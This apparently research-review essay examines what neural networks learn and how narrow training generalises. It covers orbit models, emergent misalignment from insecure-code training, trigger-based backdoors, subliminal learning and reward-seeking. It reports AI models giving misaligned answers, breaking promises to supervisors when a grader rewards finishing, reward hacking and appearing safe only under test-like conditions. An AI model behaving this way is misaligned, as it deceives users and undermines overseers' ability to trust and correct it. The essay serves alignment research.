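*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how Vafa's team presented the data. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the input did not indicate which bins were close together. The token representations the model learned gave only a rough map of space, and a model cannot calculate gravity without accurate distances.

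Liu's team used the coordinates themselves and added a little noise to past positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_t$$

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only the last two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. With more positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

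The team tried to read both kinds of quantity from inside the networks using simple linear formulas. The figures are approximate r² values, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Positions the model could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Ordinary Transformers can learn something close to Newton's law without having it built in. But the model with 100 positions, which fitted an ellipse to the orbit as Kepler did, made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore mean choosing the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one.

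This does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used only one planet, orbiting a fixed sun of constant mass. They showed that the force was present in the network, but not that the model could use it for a new task, and they only speculate that the Newtonian version would work better in unfamiliar situations. Their result does show that what a model learns depends on which parts of the input it can access, much as limiting image generators to small patches changes what they produce.

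Systems that act can also succeed without an accurate model of their surroundings. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied agents that predict the effects of their actions in simple physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some scored highly even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. When one agent had to plan using only its predictions, with camera images as input, its score fell sharply on two of three tasks because other parts of the agent were no longer making up for the errors.

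### Interpolation or reusable structure

On one reading of this evidence, models interpolate, meaning that they fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. A model that only interpolates can still be very capable if its training data are broad enough that most requests fall between those examples. On this view, performance on a new task depends mainly on how close the task is to the training data. Adding examples near the task should help, but adding well-structured data from an unrelated field should not. A model may also fail when a familiar problem takes an unfamiliar form.

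Vafa's orbit results fit this view. So do Su and colleagues' fitted curves, which suggest that training on one source of text mostly lowers the loss on that source, with only a few strong effects on others.

The other reading is that models learn reusable parts, such as a way to track the state of a board or carry out a step of a calculation. A new task should then be easy if the model already has the parts it needs, even if the task looks nothing like the training data. A few examples should be enough to indicate which parts to use, and training on unrelated material could help if it teaches the parts the task needs.

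Finzi and colleagues cite a 2024 study that supports this, in which pretraining on complex cellular automata such as rule 54 gave better results on other tasks than pretraining on simpler or more random ones. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that video models trained only to predict pixels learn to reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees". *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models use such structure. In that study, models learned to solve a cube puzzle, and some were explicitly trained on the cube's state. When the researchers replaced a model's internal record of the cube with a record of a different cube, the models trained on the cube's state were more likely to choose a good move for the substitute.

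Both views can explain an impressive success after the fact. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have combined reusable methods, or each of its steps might have been close to published mathematics. To test the two views, researchers would have to decide in advance how to measure the distance between a task and the training data, then vary distance and shared structure separately. The chess experiment comes close to such a test because both sets of models saw the same games.

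The answer may also differ from task to task. In Liu's experiment, the same kind of network learned forces or ellipses depending on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, it could predict the next one without using the force, so training it to predict did little to favour the more general rule.

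## What the account implies about how models behave

When several rules fit the training data, the one that a language model learns can affect whether it lies or gives dangerous advice. The compression account leads to a prediction about this, because text comes from writers, and knowing what kind of writer produced a text makes the rest of it easier to predict. The argument has three premises:

1. To predict text cheaply, a model infers what kind of person or process produced it.
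2. Further training changes which source the model treats as likely.
3. Changing the source everywhere takes a smaller change to the model than changing it for one topic only.

If all three hold, training on a narrow set of examples will change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. A rival explanation is that models learn to do whatever they predict will earn reward.

### Inferring the writer

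Suppose that half of all writers use British spelling and half use American, and that a document contains 100 words such as "colour" that the two groups spell differently. A model that treats each spelling as a new coin toss spends one bit on every such word, or 100 bits. A model that infers the writer's spelling habits from the first word spends one bit on that word and almost nothing on the other 99. In general, the best prediction averages over the possible sources s, weighted by how likely each one is given the text so far:

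$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=\sum_s p(s\mid\text{text})\,p(\text{next}\mid s,\text{text})$$

The same reasoning applies to a writer's era, expertise or honesty. Language models can make such inferences. Staab and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), gave GPT-4 Reddit users' comments and asked it to guess attributes such as their location, age and income. Its first guess was right up to 85% of the time. But GPT-4 guessed on request, so the result doesn't show that models rely on such inferences in ordinary prediction. A better test is to change a model's apparent source and look for effects elsewhere.

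### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant replied with insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

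In another version, the assistant wrote the same kind of insecure code, but the user explained that it was for a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not become misaligned, so learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause misalignment. The two datasets differed in what the code implied about the assistant. In the first, it was secretly harming its users, and in the second, it was helping with a lesson.

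The team also trained a model to write insecure code when a trigger phrase appeared and safe code otherwise. This model became misaligned only when the trigger was present. Evidently, a model can learn an exception when the examples show where the exception stops applying, but the original dataset contained no such examples.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, gives more direct evidence that the training had shifted the model towards a source it had already learned. They identified a pattern of internal activity that made a normal model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model behave better when weakened. In pretraining text, the pattern was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on a few hundred good examples was also enough to undo the misalignment. Researchers have since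 found similar patterns for traits such as sycophancy, although Qureshi cautions that these only offer a way to influence behaviour and do not capture everything a model represents about an idea like "evil".

### Old bird names

Training data can have this effect even if nothing in it is harmful. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, for which they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names, all now out of use, from a nineteenth-century book by John James Audubon. About 60% of the time, the model answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, it listed the electric telegraph among major recent inventions.

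Two explanations fit the 208 names equally well. The writer could be living in the nineteenth century, or could be a modern person who uses old names for birds and nothing else. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the broad explanation and the narrow one, given the data D:

$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid D)}{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid \text{broad})}{P(D\mid \text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

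Because both explanations predict the names equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the data don't change the odds. Pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century writers and very few modern ones who use old language only for birds, so the starting odds favour the broad explanation. If the narrow explanation takes ten more bits to describe, those odds are about 1,000 to 1.

Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation exactly. A learner with odds of 1,000 to 1 would answer in a nineteenth-century style almost every time, but the model does so only 60% of the time. Training seems to move the model part of the way towards the new source.

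In another experiment from the same work, the team fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it took on the murderous goals of the robot in that film. The fine-tuning examples didn't contain those goals, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

### Is the broad change really smaller?

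These experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but they don't show that the broad change is smaller than a narrow one would be. Turner, Soligo and colleagues examined this question in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport, and up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

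For a model with 14 billion parameters, a rank-1 adaptor was enough. It adds a fixed vector to one layer's output, scaled up or down depending on the input. The adaptor has fewer than 20,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as the model. Pushing every answer in one direction takes very few parameters. To push only the medical answers, the adaptor must also respond to whether a question is medical, which may or may not take many more parameters when the model already represents topics.

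To compare the two directly, the same group trained a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Soligo, Turner and colleagues describe this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). Training on bad medical advice alone produced the broad change. To get the narrow one, they had to add a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for changing the model's answers on other subjects. They then compared the two solutions:

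- For a weight change of a given size, the broad solution reached a lower loss on the bad medical advice.
- Adding random noise to the weights did more damage to the narrow solution.
- When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the broad one.

This is the best evidence for the premise that a broad change has a shorter description than a narrow one, and it fits the general bias of networks towards simple functions. However, the size of a weight change is not a description length, and Zhang and colleagues found that the size of weights is a poor guide to generalisation. The penalty may also explain some of the narrow solution's higher loss. That objection applies less to the third result, because the penalty had been removed by the time the model drifted.

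The team also found that moving the model in the broad direction affected its predictions of ordinary pretraining text more than moving it in the narrow direction did. Pretraining had probably already made the distinction between well-meaning and malicious writers useful, so further training could adjust it easily.

### Subliminal learning

Some broad changes don't come from what the training text implies about its writer. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%. Number lists from a misaligned model also made copies misaligned, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations,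 such as 666.

The preference generally did not pass between models with different initial weights, and models that only read the lists in a prompt did not acquire it either. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which started from the same weights. This suggests that the lists did not contain some clue to an owl-loving writer, since other models should have been able to find it too.

The team's explanation is a short piece of mathematics. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to each weight, so the teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to match those outputs under a squared-error loss, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's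 own change is

$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The overlap cannot be negative for any input. Training the student to imitate the teacher on lists of numbers therefore generally moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, including whatever causes the teacher's preference for owls. This is not guaranteed for a student with different initial weights, because its J is different.

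This calculation doesn't involve a short description or an inferred writer, so the compression account is at best an incomplete explanation of broad changes. But shared weights can't replace it as an explanation of the insecure code result, where giving a harmless reason for the code prevented the misalignment.

### Following the grader

Reinforcement learning suggests a different explanation of behaviour. Its training signal comes from a grader, the program or model that scores each attempt, so the model being trained might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

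Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles in a video game because this earned points. The program was reward hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward to pursue. A model that refrains from cheating on a programming task only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

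A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

1. They invented a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. One of the choices was between single and double quotation marks.
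2. A language model turned each description into thousands of fictional news articles, memos and textbooks. These documents described what the authorities preferred but not how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to copy.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped, using about 20 million tokens for each.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

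If R is the share of solutions that use style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f)\;-\;R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f)$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing authority's. The method includes an opposing authority because a model given only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. The team used training instead of a prompt because capable models may recognise an odd claim in a prompt as a test. To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each version was trained to please.

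They then tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against every other authority. Their preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so the models had not simply become more likely to obey whatever the documents described.

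In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it trained on any of the documents. Both of the early checkpoint's rates were well below its original rate, probably because so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

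Reward-seeking does not appear after every such training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two runs differed in many ways, so we can't tell why their results did.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

Training could strengthen reward-seeking because it helps in every environment, while most tricks help in only one. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by their cognitive patterns, the internal computations that influence their actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. Suppose a pattern's odds of being used double with each update in which it helps. Suppose also that a trick for one environment starts at odds of one to a thousand, and a general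 pattern of working out what the grader rewards starts at one to a million.

If all thirty updates come from one environment, they strengthen both patterns equally, and the trick's odds stay a thousand times higher. If they come from ten environments that each have their own trick, each trick's odds double only three times, to 8 to 1,000. The general pattern's odds double thirty times, to about 1,000 to 1.

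*Physics of RL* analyses a more careful toy model, in which enough variety in the training also makes reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative.

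"Do what the grader wants" is a single short rule that can replace ten separate tricks, if the model has already learned from pretraining what graders are. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* similarly argues that training tends to select computations that are simple and useful across all of its stages.

### Where the explanations disagree

The two explanations still make different predictions in several situations:

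| Situation | If behaviour follows the inferred source | If behaviour follows expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives a harmless reason for insecure code | Much less change on other topics | No difference if both versions earn the same reward |
| The model comes to believe that the grader wants the opposite of what developers want | Little change | The model sides with the grader |
| The model believes that nobody is grading it | It keeps acting like the same source | Its behaviour may no longer match what developers intended |

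The insecure-code experiment fits the source explanation, and it involved no reward because the model only learned to reproduce example answers. The late o3 checkpoint fits the reward explanation in the second situation, but Olmo 3 does not. Perhaps the source matters more while a model is learning to imitate text, and the grader matters more after a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Reward and the inferred source may both matter when a model learns to cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on blatant reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Reward explains why the model learned to cheat, and the inferred source could explain why the misalignment spread. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed. The model can earn the same reward, but cheating no longer implies a dishonest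 assistant. This partly prevents the wider misalignment, as the source explanation predicts.

The explanations also lead to different advice about training data. If models infer a source, developers should ask what a whole set of examples implies about its writer, even if each example is harmless on its own, such as a bird's name. They can state a harmless reason for unusual behaviour, or include examples of situations where it should not occur. If models seek reward, the wording of the examples matters less than what the graders have in common. Developers need graders that are hard to fool, and should test for reward-seeking throughout training.

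Neither explanation predicts which of several possible characters a model will develop. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small Qwen model chose its own rewards during reinforcement learning. All 60 runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models ranged from one that claimed human feelings to one that professed loyalty to the Party. This was a toy project, and the rewards could differ between runs, but it shows that small random differences can lead to very different characters.

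The reward explanation is also vague about a reward-seeker's aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several aims that training could reinforce, including reward over a whole episode and the return credited to a single action. Models with these different aims could behave alike in training and differ later. Hoogland's *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) concludes more generally that behaviour in training isn't enough to predict behaviour in use, and that researchers also need to study the structures inside a model.

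### Training on a wider range of decisions

If narrow bad examples can make a model worse in general, good examples might make it better in general. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They added a small amount of training to a model's ordinary post-training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations from fields like health and education.

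According to OpenAI, the model improved on dozens of tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. It improved on apparently unrelated behaviour even when the new examples came from only one field, and it became harder to steer towards harm. The team did not isolate what made the improvements persist.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B using open data and 100 steps of GRPO, but the effects on two newer models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic examples were not good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

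*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for going much further and compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, but may fail on a two-tined wooden fork seen from below. By this comparison, a model trained on ordinary chatbot conversations and then left to run the world would be in roughly the same position as the network shown the wooden fork. The post therefore proposes training on the decisions that matter most, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control. It also proposes varying details such as the setting and length of the conversation, so that the model learns to ignore them.

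This would turn some out-of-distribution decisions into in-distribution ones, where good performance in training is better evidence of good performance later. But according to the post, little research has tested the idea directly on alignment, and it doesn't address models that behave well in training while pursuing another goal. It could also backfire. If most of a model's training rewards pursuing power and a small part teaches it to conclude that it would never seek power, a model that reasons well may decide that the small part was wrong.

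Good test scores are not enough to show that such training works, because a reward-seeking model would also try to do well on a test it recognised. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned shortcuts, including appearing safe only in test-like situations. In some cases, their normal scores stayed the same or improved as the shortcuts became more common.

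Variety should also encourage reward-seeking if every new example comes with a grader, because the examples then have almost nothing in common except that satisfying the grader is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of tasks can remove reward-seeking. They argue that a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores as well as a model with the intended aims, so training does not penalise it. A reward-seeker would still score well if developers varied the graders too, as long as it worked out what each new one rewarded.
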